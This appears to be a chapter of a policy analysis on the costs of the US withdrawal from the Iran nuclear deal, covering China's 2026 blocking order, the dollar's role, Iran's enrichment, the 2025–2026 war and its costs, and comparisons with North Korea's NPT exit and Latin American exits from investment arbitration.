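Between March 2025 and April 2026 the United States put five Chinese refineries on its sanctions list. This froze any American assets they had, barred Americans from dealing with them, and exposed their foreign banks and suppliers to penalties. The last and by far the most important of the five was Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian, which can process about 400,000 barrels a day. It is privately owned, like the small Chinese refineries known as teapots, but is much larger. The U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Global Network Fueling Iran's Oil Trade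 and Shadow Fleet* described it as one of Iran's largest customers.

Hengli denied ever having traded with Iran and said its suppliers had guaranteed that none of its crude came from sanctioned sources. Its parent company's shares fell by as much as 10 per cent. The group also cut the sanctioned refinery's stake in its Singapore trading arm from 100 per cent to 5 per cent and transferred the rest to Chinese local government entities, according to Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026). If forged papers are as common as OFAC says, some refiners may not know where their oil comes from, though a steep discount should make them suspicious.

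On 2 May 2026 China's commerce ministry ordered that nobody recognise, enforce or observe the American sanctions on the five refineries. It was the first use of rules the ministry had issued in January 2021. The drafters had studied the EU's law, and both sets of rules require companies to report foreign restrictions within 30 days, allow exemptions, and let injured companies sue for damages. But the European law lists American statutes, whereas the Chinese order names the refineries. A bank in China that closes the account of Hengli, one of the five, soon after the American announcement would therefore find it hard to claim an unrelated commercial reason.

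Under the Chinese rules, the ministry can warn companies, order them to change their conduct, and impose fines of unspecified amounts, according to *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026), a guide from the American law firm Morrison Foerster. OFAC's vagueness made European companies overestimate the risk of staying in Iran, and unspecified Chinese fines could similarly make banks overestimate the risk of obeying Washington.

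Foreign companies in China already faced lawsuits over American sanctions. In February and March 2026 the state-controlled company Haiyue Energy sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks, in Beijing and Shanghai, to recover about $40 million it had sent through the banks in 2023 to pay for oil. The banks never completed the transfers, and in 2024 they told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or released it to OFAC. Both courts accepted the cases. If Haiyue wins, the banks will have to repay money they withheld to comply with American law.

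Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio responded to the order by saying that anyone complying with it, including foreign banks, would risk secondary sanctions and could lose access to the American financial system. A Chinese bank with dollar business therefore risked American penalties if it kept Hengli as a customer and Chinese penalties if it dropped the company.

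Banks reacted cautiously. Bloomberg's *China's unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026) described lenders to Hengli "scrambling" to understand the order and asking the banking regulator for an explanation. Hengli's parent company had planned for 235 billion yuan ($34.4 billion) of bank credit in 2026, so a lot of money was at stake. Bloomberg also reported that Beijing had until then quietly let its largest companies comply with American sanctions. The order leaves some room for that to continue, because a bank can apply for an exemption or move its dealings into yuan, where American officials are less likely to see them.

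China has long kept its large banks away from this risk. In 2012 the United States cut off the Bank of Kunlun, a small lender controlled by the state oil company CNPC, for its dealings with Iranian banks. Kunlun had little dollar business to lose, and it went on handling payments for Iranian oil while the big state banks kept their American accounts. But even Kunlun told customers in October 2018 that it would stop taking Iranian payments.

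### What happened after the order

After visiting Beijing in May, Trump said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the five refineries, according to media reports cited by Morrison Foerster. The United States was then at war with Iran. In June the two countries signed a memorandum of understanding meant to end the fighting, and on 22 June the Treasury issued a 60-day licence for sales of Iranian oil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. issues temporary license for Iranian oil sales* (2026). For a few weeks, the purchases that China had defended were legal under American rules too. The memorandum had collapsed by mid-July.

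On 24 August the Treasury began what it called Operation Economic Outcast, promising to "sever every economic lifeline" of the Iranian government (*Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*). The new sanctions covered nearly 60 targets, including companies in mainland China and Hong Kong, but no major Chinese bank (Tang and Amiri, *The U.S. declared an 'onslaught' on Iran. China's banks got a pass*, 2026). Four days later the Treasury took away the American correspondent accounts of an Egyptian bank's branches in the United Arab Emirates, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). So the United States was still willing to cut off a foreign bank if its home country could do little in return.

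Analysts quoted by Tang and Amiri mostly attributed the leniency to timing. Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September, and neither government wanted to endanger the visit or the truce in their trade war. China had also just retaliated against American restrictions unrelated to Iran. On 5 August it tightened controls on exports of drone parts to the United States and penalised several American organisations, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). These measures, along with China's earlier controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need, gave Washington reason to expect a response if it sanctioned a large Chinese bank.

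In The National's *US sanctions add pressure to China's Iranian oil trade* (2026), Neil Quilliam of Chatham House, a London think tank, thought that without measures against the big banks, China could keep importing Iranian oil with relatively little disruption. Imports had already fallen sharply, however. In July and August, China received only about 530,000 barrels of Iranian oil a day through the Strait of Hormuz, 72 per cent less than at the peak of October 2024. The article attributes the fall since the start of the war to the blockade of the strait and to Houthi attacks on shipping in the Red Sea.

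The figures for 2026 are uncertain. The Hong Kong Economic Journal cites the same tracking company, Kpler, for an average of about 1.2 million barrels a day over the year to late August, only slightly below 2025. The gap between the two figures may come from oil already in tankers and storage off Malaysia and China when the war began, which refineries could draw on for months. On either figure, the sanctions on five refineries seem to have reduced the trade less than warships did. In 2019, by contrast, the United States cut Europe's purchases of Iranian oil to almost nothing with financial threats alone.

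By September the flow had dropped to about a third of its 2025 level, and the teapots were looking for other suppliers. According to Gornall, Chinese refineries had agreed to buy up to 20 million barrels (about 330,000 a day) for October and November, much of it discounted Iraqi crude. The refineries had no political motive for buying from Iran or for switching.

The Treasury kept looking for Iran's payment channels. On 23 November it sanctioned dozens more people and companies, and its financial crimes unit identified nearly $15 billion of transactions between January 2025 and August 2026 that were possibly linked to Iranian "shadow banking" (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*). Selling 1.4 million barrels of oil a day at $60 a barrel would bring in about $50 billion over the same 20 months. American officials could evidently still trace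 some of Iran's money.

### Why China managed more than Europe

| | Europe, 2018–2023 | China, 2020–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the dollar | Most large companies and banks relied on American finance, and small exporters relied on those banks | Large banks and state oil companies relied on it; many teapots did not |
| State control of banks | Governments could not make private banks accept payments | The state owns the largest banks, but let them comply with US sanctions |
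| Willingness to retaliate | A blocking law with small fines, and no measures against American companies | A blocking order, lawsuits against American banks' subsidiaries, export controls |
| Iranian oil bought | Almost none after May 2019 | About 1.4 million barrels a day in 2025 |

The factor in the first row explains most of the difference in oil purchases. The teapots had been buying large amounts for years before Beijing issued its order, so neither the order nor the threat of Chinese lawsuits could have created the trade. Europe also had small companies with no American business, but it lacked banks that could serve them without worrying about access to dollars, and it had no refineries that sold only at home, paid in their own currency and were free to ignore US sanctions.

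State ownership of banks mattered less than one might expect. Beijing could have told its largest banks to finance Iranian trade, but for years it chose to protect their access to dollars instead. State control probably helped a little by letting Beijing confine the risk to a few lenders like Kunlun. European governments couldn't do even that, though they owned some banks.

Europe's history suggests that retaliation becomes important when the United States considers a larger target. In 1996 Europe had a blocking law and a credible threat of a trade dispute, and Clinton backed down. In 2018 it had only the same law. But American powers over foreign banks had also grown in between, so comparing the two cases doesn't isolate the effect of the trade threat. China's case is also ambiguous. Cutting off one of the world's largest banks would do great damage to American finance, which would be a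 reason to spare it even if China never retaliated. Either that damage or the threat of retaliation could explain what the United States did in August 2026.

### The dollar's share since 2018

If American sanctions are weakening US control over international finance, the dollar's role in world finance should be shrinking. According to IMF data, the dollar made up about 71 per cent of central banks' disclosed reserves in 1999, 62 per cent at the end of 2018 and about 57 per cent in 2025. Its share fell by roughly half a percentage point a year before the US left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and by about 0.7 points a year afterwards. Part of the later drop came from the dollar's fall against other currencies in 2025, which reduces its share even if no central bank sells any dollars. The freezing of Russia's reserves in 2022 also gave central banks a much stronger reason to diversify than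 anything that happened to Iran.

The dollar's share of international payments sent through SWIFT rose from about 40 per cent in 2018 to nearly half in 2025, though some of that increase probably reflects changes in how banks send euro payments. The Bank for International Settlements found that the dollar was on one side of 88 per cent of currency trades in April 2019 and 89 per cent in April 2025.

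The yuan's share of payments through SWIFT grew from about 2 per cent in 2018 to 3 per cent in 2025. Many yuan payments go through CIPS, China's own clearing system, which began in 2015. CIPS handled about 26 trillion yuan in 2018 and 175 trillion, or some $24 trillion, in 2024. CHIPS, the main private system for clearing large dollar payments, handles as much as CIPS's 2024 total in two or three weeks. Many banks that use CIPS still send their instructions through SWIFT, so yuan payments are not always hidden from US authorities.

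These totals give little support to the claim that the 2018 exit has weakened the dollar generally. However, Clayton and colleagues expected the United States to lose most of its power while a Chinese alternative grew from 1 to 10 per cent of the market, and the yuan is now in that range. By 2024 China settled about half of its cross-border payments in yuan, which is ample for buying oil from Iran, a country with few other customers. A Chinese refinery can now pay Iran without using dollars, but the state bank that lends to the refinery's parent company still needs them every day.

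## Whether Iran's nuclear advance and the 2026 war belong on the US bill

Up to the end of 2020, leaving the Iran deal had cost the United States almost no trade, but other kinds of costs followed. The United States lost its right to bring back UN sanctions, Iran enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits, and in 2021 and 2022 Iran demanded a guarantee that no American president could give. The United States then bombed Iran in June 2025 and went to war with it in February 2026. The war cost far more than the rest, so the total cost of leaving depends mainly on how much of the war one blames on the exit.

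### The right to restore UN sanctions

The UN embargo on conventional arms sales to Iran was due to end on 18 October 2020, and the Trump administration wanted to extend it. On 14 August, the Security Council voted on an American draft, which needed nine votes to pass. It received two, with two against and 11 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Announces Failure to Adopt Text on Iran Sanctions* (2020). Only the Dominican Republic sided with the United States, as the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Rejects Iran Arms Embargo Extension* reported. Britain, France and Germany abstained, although they also worried about Iran buying weapons.

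Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo tried to use snapback, the veto-proof way to restore UN sanctions that was open only to participants in the deal. *United States Fails to Secure Multilateral Snapback Sanctions Against Iran* (2021), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes Washington's argument that it still had a participant's rights because the Security Council had named the United States as a participant when it endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. But in May 2018 Trump had ordered his officials to "cease the participation of the United States" in the deal.

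In their *Statement by the United Kingdom, France and Germany on the JCPoA*, the three European governments replied that the United States had stopped being a participant on the day it left. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members wrote to its president to reject the American claim, according to The Iran Primer, and he declined to act on it. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time of the exit, agreed, writing in an article quoted by the Iranian state news agency IRNA (2020) that those who denied Washington's standing were "right". On 19 September the United States declared that the UN sanctions were back in force, but almost every other government ignored the declaration.

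The practical loss was small at first. The embargo ended in October, but Washington threatened arms sellers with its own sanctions, and Iran seems to have bought few major weapons. In *A security dilemma made worse*, a paper for the think tank Defense Priorities, Kelanic (2026) describes an air force that still relied on Soviet-made aircraft and American ones from before the 1979 revolution, and that stayed on the ground when Israel attacked in June 2025.

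The three European governments had kept the right to trigger snapback by staying in the deal, and they used it on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. They had offered to wait if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got only four votes, and the UN sanctions returned nine days later. Russia and China disputed the legality of this attempt too, but most of the Council now supported it.

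The United States therefore got the return of UN sanctions it had wanted, but five years late and on a date its allies chose. This cost was modest because the allies had come to share the American position. If they had still been defending the deal in 2025, Washington would have had no way to restore the sanctions.

### Iran's enrichment after 2018

Iran kept to the deal for a year after the United States left, then in July 2019 exceeded the limits on both its stock of enriched uranium and its level of enrichment. In January 2020, after an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, Iran announced that it would no longer observe the limits on centrifuges. It began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel.

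The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported the following stocks, in kilograms of uranium. The deal's 300-kilogram limit applies to a uranium compound and is equivalent to about 203 kilograms of uranium.

| Date | US president | All enriched uranium (kg) | Enriched to 60% (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit under the deal | | 203 | 0 |
| November 2020 | Trump | 2,443 | 0 |
| November 2021 | Biden | 2,490 | 18 |
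| November 2022 | Biden | 3,674 | 62 |
| November 2023 | Biden | 4,487 | 128 |
| November 2024 | Biden | 6,604 | 182 |
| June 2025 | Trump | 9,875 | 441 |

By the agency's measure, about 42 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten. Kushner (2026), in the Times of Israel opinion article *Did Leaving the Iran Nuclear Deal Bring Us Closer to War?*, points out that Iran could have produced the material for a first bomb in weeks, compared with about a year under the deal. Making a usable weapon would have taken longer, and American intelligence agencies concluded in March 2025 that Iran had not decided to build one.

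Kelanic thinks Iran built up its stock of enriched uranium to trade it for sanctions relief. She notes that Iran had arranged its centrifuges to stop at 60 per cent, short of weapons grade, and that the IAEA carried out 493 inspections there in 2024. Iran's openness with the inspectors fits her reading, but the stock shortened the route to a bomb whatever Iran intended, and Israeli and American planners had to consider what a later Iranian government might do with it.

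The United States has also lost information. When it left the nuclear deal in 2018, inspectors had regular access to Iran's declared sites. Iran has not let them into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The day before the bombing began, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, and it cannot establish how much there is now or where it is (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). In November 2026 the United States joined Britain, France and Germany in pressing Iran to let inspectors return (Murphy,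 *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

### The guarantee that Iran wanted

As a candidate in 2020, Joe Biden promised to rejoin the deal if Iran complied strictly with it. Talks began in Vienna in April 2021, with European diplomats carrying messages between the American and Iranian delegations. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave again.

Biden could not guarantee that future presidents would stay in the nuclear deal. The 2015 agreement did not bind them, and he had no prospect of getting the Senate votes for a treaty, which a later president could probably have left anyway. Congress could also have repealed any law that lifted the sanctions.

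Iran also needed the guarantee because foreign companies would make their own guesses about the next president. Suppose that in early 2022 a European manufacturer was considering a €100 million factory in Iran that would earn €20 million a year. The company would need five years to recover its money, but the next presidential term began in less than three, so if it trusted only Biden, it could count on recovering less than €60 million. It would stay away, and Iran would get less from sanctions relief than it had in 2016, even if Biden kept all his promises.

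The negotiators looked for substitutes. They reportedly discussed letting foreign companies complete their contracts if Washington left again, and letting Iran store its advanced centrifuges instead of destroying them, so that it could restart quickly. Both measures would have made a second American exit less damaging to Iran, but storing the centrifuges would also have made the restored deal weaker than the original. The delayed-cost view predicts worse terms of this kind.

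It is hard to say how much the demand contributed to the failure of the talks. By March 2022 the two sides were close to an agreement. Russia then asked for assurances that the sanctions over Ukraine would not affect its trade with Iran. Iran wanted the US to take the Revolutionary Guards off its list of terrorist organisations, where Trump had put them in 2019, and the IAEA to end an inquiry into old traces of uranium. Western governments largely lost interest in the talks after Iran violently suppressed protests that autumn and supplied drones to Russia.

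### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Trump reopened talks with Iran in April 2025. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The campaign lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. According to Kelanic, the Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by up to two years, and the director of national intelligence told Congress in March 2026 that Iran had neither rebuilt the plants nor resumed enrichment.

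On 28 February 2026, while the United States and Iran were still negotiating, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and bombed Iran's navy and missile sites for 39 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. Iran struck targets in at least 13 countries, including as many as 20 American military installations. The Iranian government survived, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. American intelligence agencies judged the son more open than his father to building a bomb.

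### Iran's own chokepoint

About a fifth of the world's oil, some 20 million barrels a day, normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran attacked at least 22 merchant ships during the main phase of the war, and most shipping companies stopped using the strait. Gulf producers had to cut output by as much as 14.4 million barrels a day, which Kelanic calls the largest supply shock in the history of the oil market.

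Iran did not have to sink many ships to deter others, for much the same reason that Washington did not have to punish many companies in 2018. Suppose a ship worth $200 million would earn its owner $4 million from the passage. Once the chance of losing the ship passes 2 per cent, the voyage loses money on average, even without counting the danger to the crew. In early May the US Navy began guiding ships through the strait, but it gave up after barely two days, when an Iranian barrage led Saudi Arabia and Kuwait to deny the US use of their airspace and bases.

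American planners had expected for decades that Iran might close the strait, but only as a last resort, because doing so would stop Iran's own oil exports. *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* (Ewers and Tabatabai, 2026) shows that Iran instead closed it selectively. It kept out the ships of its enemies and their partners, charged others a toll in Chinese currency, and let its own cargoes through. This gave a sanctioned country control of a chokepoint while its own trade continued, until the American blockade of Iranian ports in April cut off much of that trade.

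Kelanic reports tolls of around $2 million a ship, or about $1 a barrel for the largest tankers. If Iran collected $1 on each of 20 million barrels a day, it would earn about $7 billion a year, well short of the roughly $44 billion a year in oil sales it lost after the American exit. The closure was worth more to Iran as a bargaining tool. Kelanic expects even that value to decline, because buyers will build pipelines and use less oil, much as they did after the Arab oil embargo of 1973.

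The closure does not fit the counter-leverage view neatly. Iran had the same coastline in 2018, but it did not close the strait when the United States left the deal or when Iranian oil exports collapsed the next year. It did so only after the United States and Israel tried to overthrow its government. The economic cost of the closure can therefore be attributed to the exit only to the extent that the war can.

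### What the war cost

Boot's *Was It Worth It?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) cites a Moody's Analytics estimate that the war had cost American consumers and taxpayers about $132 billion by mid-June. The largest share came from petrol prices, which peaked at an average of $4.56 a gallon. Brown University researchers put the extra cost of energy at $51.8 billion by 1 June, or $395 per household (Center for American Progress, *Trump's Failed War in Iran Echoes Bush's Iraq Blunder*, 2026).

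The two estimates overlap, so they cannot be added. They also measure losses to households and the government, which are larger than the loss to the country as a whole, because American oil companies earned more from the same high prices.

In July the Pentagon put its direct operating costs at $37.5 billion and acknowledged that the figure was incomplete. Linda Bilmes of Harvard expects the final cost to reach $1 trillion, including replacement munitions, decades of medical care for veterans, and interest on the borrowing. Her total is much less certain than Moody's because much of the spending has yet to happen. The dollar figures also leave out some of the damage to military readiness. According to Boot, the United States used more than half of its Patriot air-defence missiles and may need up to six years to replace the munitions it fired, which leaves it less prepared for a war with China.

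By August, at least 18 American service members had died. Boot counted more than 3,375 deaths in Iran by June, and some estimates put the cost of rebuilding the country at $300 billion. The Gulf states suffered about $58 billion of damage. Asian countries that depend on Gulf fuel ran short and had to ration it, so other countries again bore much of the harm from an American decision.

### The June 2026 memorandum and its collapse

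On 17 June Trump signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium and could immediately sell its oil freely. Boot adds that the United States promised to lift all its sanctions eventually, release frozen Iranian money and provide a $300 billion reconstruction fund. Iran promised free passage through the strait for only 60 days, and the two governments left the future of its nuclear programme to further talks.

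These terms were much worse for the United States than those of 2015, when Iran accepted detailed limits on its nuclear programme for years ahead and most American primary sanctions stayed in place. But the exit's damage to American credibility was probably not the main reason. Boot thinks the United States made the concessions largely to reopen the strait, and any American government in that position would have had to offer something similar. Distrust may have had more effect on what Iran wanted up front. Iran got oil revenue immediately, while its most important nuclear concessions were still to be negotiated.

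The memorandum lasted less than a month. In early July Iran attacked merchant ships that were sailing along the coast of Oman instead of through Iranian waters, and the United States bombed Iranian bases in response. On 13 July Trump announced that he was restoring the American naval blockade of Iran, which removed the last remaining concession to Iran (ABC News, *Trump's Strait of Hormuz blockade erases the last concession to Iran*, 2026). By then Iran had earned at least $5 billion from oil since mid-June, according to an estimate cited in *Trump's Iran Deal Has Collapsed, Leaving the U.S. With Few Good Options* (Boot, 2026).

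Later attempts have failed too. In September, negotiators in New York discussed reopening the Strait of Hormuz in exchange for an end to the blockade (The Straits Times, *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz*, 2026). Trump rejected Iran's offer a few days later but kept talks open (Edwards, *Why Trump rejected Iran's Hormuz deal but kept the negotiating channel open*, 2026). In early November, American officials spoke of progress in indirect talks (AFP, *US signals 'progress' in talks with Iran to avert renewed war*, 2026).

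By 1 December Trump had said that he was no longer looking for an agreement, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf oil exports* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera report. Iran calls the current situation "no war, no peace". It carried out a record 35 attacks on ships in October and 21 in November, and its parliament's speaker threatened to stop all Gulf oil exports if the blockade continued. Iranian inflation was nearly 89 per cent in October, and a dollar cost more than three million rials. On 4 December Mohsen Rezaei, a senior Iranian official, said that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until the United States met Iran's demands (Israel National News, *Iran challenges Trump over Hormuz, refuses to back down on seven demands*, 2026).

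### The link between the exit and the war

If the United States and Iran had both kept to the deal, its limits on enrichment and the uranium stock would have applied until 2031. In June 2025 Iran would have had about 200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and would still have needed about a year to make the material for a bomb. Israel would have had a much weaker argument that it had to strike immediately. Kushner blames the exit for war, arguing that it replaced a flawed but working set of limits with a situation in which Israeli and American leaders thought time was running out.

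Defenders of the exit make a serious argument that the deal would only have postponed the crisis. The arms embargo was to end in 2020, the UN restrictions on missiles in 2023 and the option to snap back UN sanctions in October 2025. The limits on centrifuges were to start easing in early 2026. Barack Obama acknowledged in 2015 that by the deal's thirteenth year or so, advanced centrifuges could have cut the time Iran needed to produce enough material for a bomb to almost nothing. On this view, the United States confronted Iran while Iran was poor and its allies were weak, instead of waiting until the 2030s, when it would have had a large legal enrichment industry and years of oil income. But a crisis postponed for a decade may never happen, and governments could have used the time to negotiate an extension.

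Sanctions may also have led Iran to offer better terms than the 2015 deal. According to Kelanic, Oman's foreign minister announced just before the February 2026 attack that Iran had agreed to keep no stock of nuclear material. The 2015 deal had allowed it 300 kilograms. It is hard to know whether Iran would have carried this out. If the offer was real, it supports the argument for economic pressure but makes the decision to attack harder to defend.

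Trump gave four reasons for the war: Iran's nuclear activities, its missiles, its support for armed groups abroad, and its killing of protesters. The 2015 deal covered only the first, and Iran's enrichment plants had been out of action since June 2025. The US exit therefore explains the 2025 strikes better than the 2026 war. But the two attacks are connected. Ewers and Tabatabai suggest that Trump may have expected the second to go as smoothly as the first. Iran's large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which it could not have had under the deal, was also still somewhere in the country.

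The Biden administration had four years to restore the deal and did not, and Iran produced its first 60 per cent uranium during that time. This weakens the case for blaming everything on the US exit in 2018. But Iran's demand for a guarantee against another withdrawal came directly from that exit, and Trump had added sanctions, such as the terrorist listing of the Revolutionary Guards, that were politically difficult to remove. Biden's failure was therefore partly a consequence of Trump's decision. Iran also had a choice. It could have kept within the limits and relied on European sympathy, although it was getting very little trade in return.

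Critics of the exit disagree about how free the choice to attack Iran was. Kushner thinks the exit left Israel and the United States with no real alternative by 2026. The Center for American Progress also links the exit to the war but calls the attack a war of choice and notes that earlier presidents had rejected Israel's arguments for one. The more freely Trump chose to attack, the less the 2018 exit explains the war. Even if the United States had stayed in the deal in 2018, Trump might still have left it after returning to office in 2025.

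### A low, a middle and a high bill

One way to divide the cost is to compare the chance of war after the exit with the chance if the United States had stayed:

share of the war due to the exit = 1 − (chance of war after staying ÷ chance of war after leaving)

Suppose the chance of war by 2026 was 20 per cent after the exit. If it would have been 18 per cent without the exit, the exit added 2 of the 20 points and accounts for 10 per cent of the war. If it would have been 12 per cent, the share is 40 per cent, and if it would have been 4 per cent, the share is 80 per cent. Nobody can measure these probabilities, but someone who blames the exit for almost the whole war has to believe that war would have been very unlikely under the deal, even with Trump back in office and Israel at war with Iran's allies.

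In the table, the American bill is a share of either Moody's $132 billion or Bilmes's $1 trillion. The Iranian bill is the same share of the $300 billion cost of rebuilding, plus about $88 billion for two years of lost oil sales, a loss Iran would have suffered even without a war. Each percentage is the bill divided by the size of that country's economy, about $30 trillion for the United States and $445 billion for Iran (as of 2017).

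| Share of the war due to the exit | US bill (Moody's) | US bill (Bilmes) | Iran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 10% | $13bn (0.04%) | $100bn (0.3%) | $118bn (27%) |
| Middle: 40% | $53bn (0.2%) | $400bn (1.3%) | $208bn (47%) |
| High: 80% | $106bn (0.4%) | $800bn (2.7%) | $328bn (74%) |

The middle row fits the evidence best. If the exit accounts for about 70 per cent of the June 2025 strikes, and those strikes for about 60 per cent of the later war, then the exit accounts for roughly 40 per cent of that war. A defender of the exit would choose the low row and subtract the benefit of keeping money from Iran for eight years. That benefit is uncertain, because Iran kept arming its allies throughout, and Ewers and Tabatabai attribute those allies' weakness to Israeli attacks.

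Even in the low row, the US bill based on Moody's figure is several times the roughly $2 billion profit Boeing might have made on its lost Iranian orders at a 10 per cent margin. In the middle row, it is about 25 times that profit. The view that leaving was nearly free for the US therefore holds for trade but not for security, unless one thinks the exit had almost nothing to do with the war.

Iran still paid far more in every row relative to the size of its economy. On Bilmes's figure, the United States pays more dollars than Iran in the middle and high rows, but its economy is nearly 70 times as large. The Iranian bill also leaves out the deaths, the oil sales lost after 2020 and the effects of the blockade.

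## What leaving costs weaker states

Iran suffered heavily when another state left an agreement, but weaker states also leave agreements themselves. North Korea, three South American governments and Britain have all done so since 2003, with very different consequences.

### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. A member may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. *NPT Withdrawal*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, describes the notice period as the Council's chance to deal with any exit that might threaten peace.

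By its own count, North Korea gave the UN Security Council one day's notice that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had first given three months' notice in 1993, then suspended it during talks with the United States, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The Acronym Institute explains that when North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it was resuming the old notice, it considered itself out of the treaty the next day. Other governments counted three months from January and expected the withdrawal to take effect on 10 April.

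In practice, North Korea had broken with the treaty earlier. It cut the seals on its reactor and fuel reprocessing plant in late December 2002, and the inspectors left on the last day of the year, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*.

When the Council met on 9 April 2003, American officials wanted a statement condemning North Korea, but China had already said it would reject one (PBS, 2003). China and Russia feared that a condemnation would escalate the crisis, according to RFE/RL (2003), and North Korea had said it would regard one as a prelude to war. The Council did not agree on a statement. VOA's *Security Council Fails to Agree on Statement Condemning N. Korea's Nuclear Program* (2003) reported that the American ambassador, John Negroponte, nevertheless said he was satisfied with the session.

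The Council imposed its first broad sanctions in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test and three and a half years after the exit. The sanctions had little effect for a long time because North Korea could trade with China instead. *International Isolation and Regional Inequality*, a study of satellite images of night-time lights, found that when sanctions increased, the capital, the manufacturing cities and the trading towns near China became brighter relative to the rest of the country.

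The sanctions that hurt North Korea came after its nuclear and missile tests of 2016 and 2017. Together they banned nearly all of its exports and restricted its fuel imports, according to the National Committee on North Korea's *North Korea's Shackled Economy*. China, by far its largest customer, voted for all of them. North Korea's exports fell from $2.9 billion in 2016 to $260 million in 2019, according to the Cato Institute (2021), while rice prices and exchange rates in its markets held fairly steady.

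The sanctions hurt North Koreans even though prices stayed steady. The UN had not banned food imports, so rice could stay affordable while factories lost their customers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) used differences between North Korean regions to estimate that the sanctions cut manufacturing output by 12.9 per cent and real income by 15.3 per cent. North Korea publishes almost no statistics, so these estimates are much less precise than they look. The pandemic cannot explain the fall in exports up to 2019, because the border with China did not close until 2020.

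### The price of the exit and the price of the bomb

A 15 per cent loss of income is larger than most estimates of what Iran lost in the two years after the American exit, but it is hard to attribute to North Korea's departure from the treaty. North Korea's main benefit from its nuclear restraint was 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year under a 1994 agreement with the United States. Washington had suspended those shipments before North Korea left, and the Southeast Missourian's *Security Council refuses to condemn North Korea* describes the exit as retaliation for the suspension. An international consortium was also building two power reactors there under the same agreement. It suspended the work at the end of 2003 and later abandoned it, but Washington had already accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme and might have stopped the project anyway.

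North Korea faced almost no retaliation for the act of leaving the NPT. It left in order to build a bomb, but it might have faced the later sanctions even if it had stayed, because it had expelled the inspectors while still a member and could have tested a weapon in breach of the treaty. Iran stayed in the NPT and had tested nothing, yet the Security Council imposed sanctions on it in December 2006, two months after doing the same to North Korea. India and Pakistan never joined, and after they tested weapons in 1998, the United States lifted most of its sanctions on them within about three years. Other governments seem to have based their penalties on a country's weapons programme and on their need for its cooperation, and membership of the treaty made little difference.

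Leaving did North Korea little harm, even though it was poor, isolated and controlled no economic chokepoint, because it had a protector on the Security Council and could threaten South Korea with war.

### Three exits from investment arbitration

Bolivia in 2007, Ecuador in 2009 and Venezuela in 2012 gave notice that they were leaving the convention on investment disputes. Under this treaty, a World Bank body hears foreign companies' claims against governments, for example when a state takes over an oil field. All three governments had recently seized foreign energy businesses or renegotiated their contracts, and they considered the tribunals biased towards investors.

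The exits cost them little, partly because leaving changed little. Companies could still sue under bilateral investment treaties. Many of these treaties allow cases before other tribunals and protect existing investments for ten years or more after a state cancels the treaty. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2024) cites research showing that states that quit investment treaties keep most of their legal obligations to investors, because so many of the treaties overlap. Leaving also did not end cases that had already begun. In 2019 a tribunal under the convention ordered Venezuela to pay the American oil company ConocoPhillips more than $8 billion for assets the government had taken in 2007.

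The benefits of staying were also modest. Investment treaties were supposed to bring more foreign capital to developing countries that let investors sue them. Huikuri (2021), in *Withdrawing from International Regimes*, notes that the treaties have led to a growing number of lawsuits without substantially increasing investment. By 2017 governments were ending more investment treaties than they signed.

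Huikuri argues that bargaining power explains why only some dissatisfied governments leave investment treaties. She defines bargaining power as having alternatives to the agreement. A government that can protect investors through its own laws or other treaties does not depend on any one treaty, so it can leave or demand new terms. Her statistics on bilateral treaties link greater bargaining power with more terminations and renegotiations, and her interviews suggest that officials weigh these alternatives deliberately. Ecuador ended its investment treaties outright, the last of them in 2017, whereas Indonesia began cancelling its treaties in 2014 mainly to negotiate better ones.

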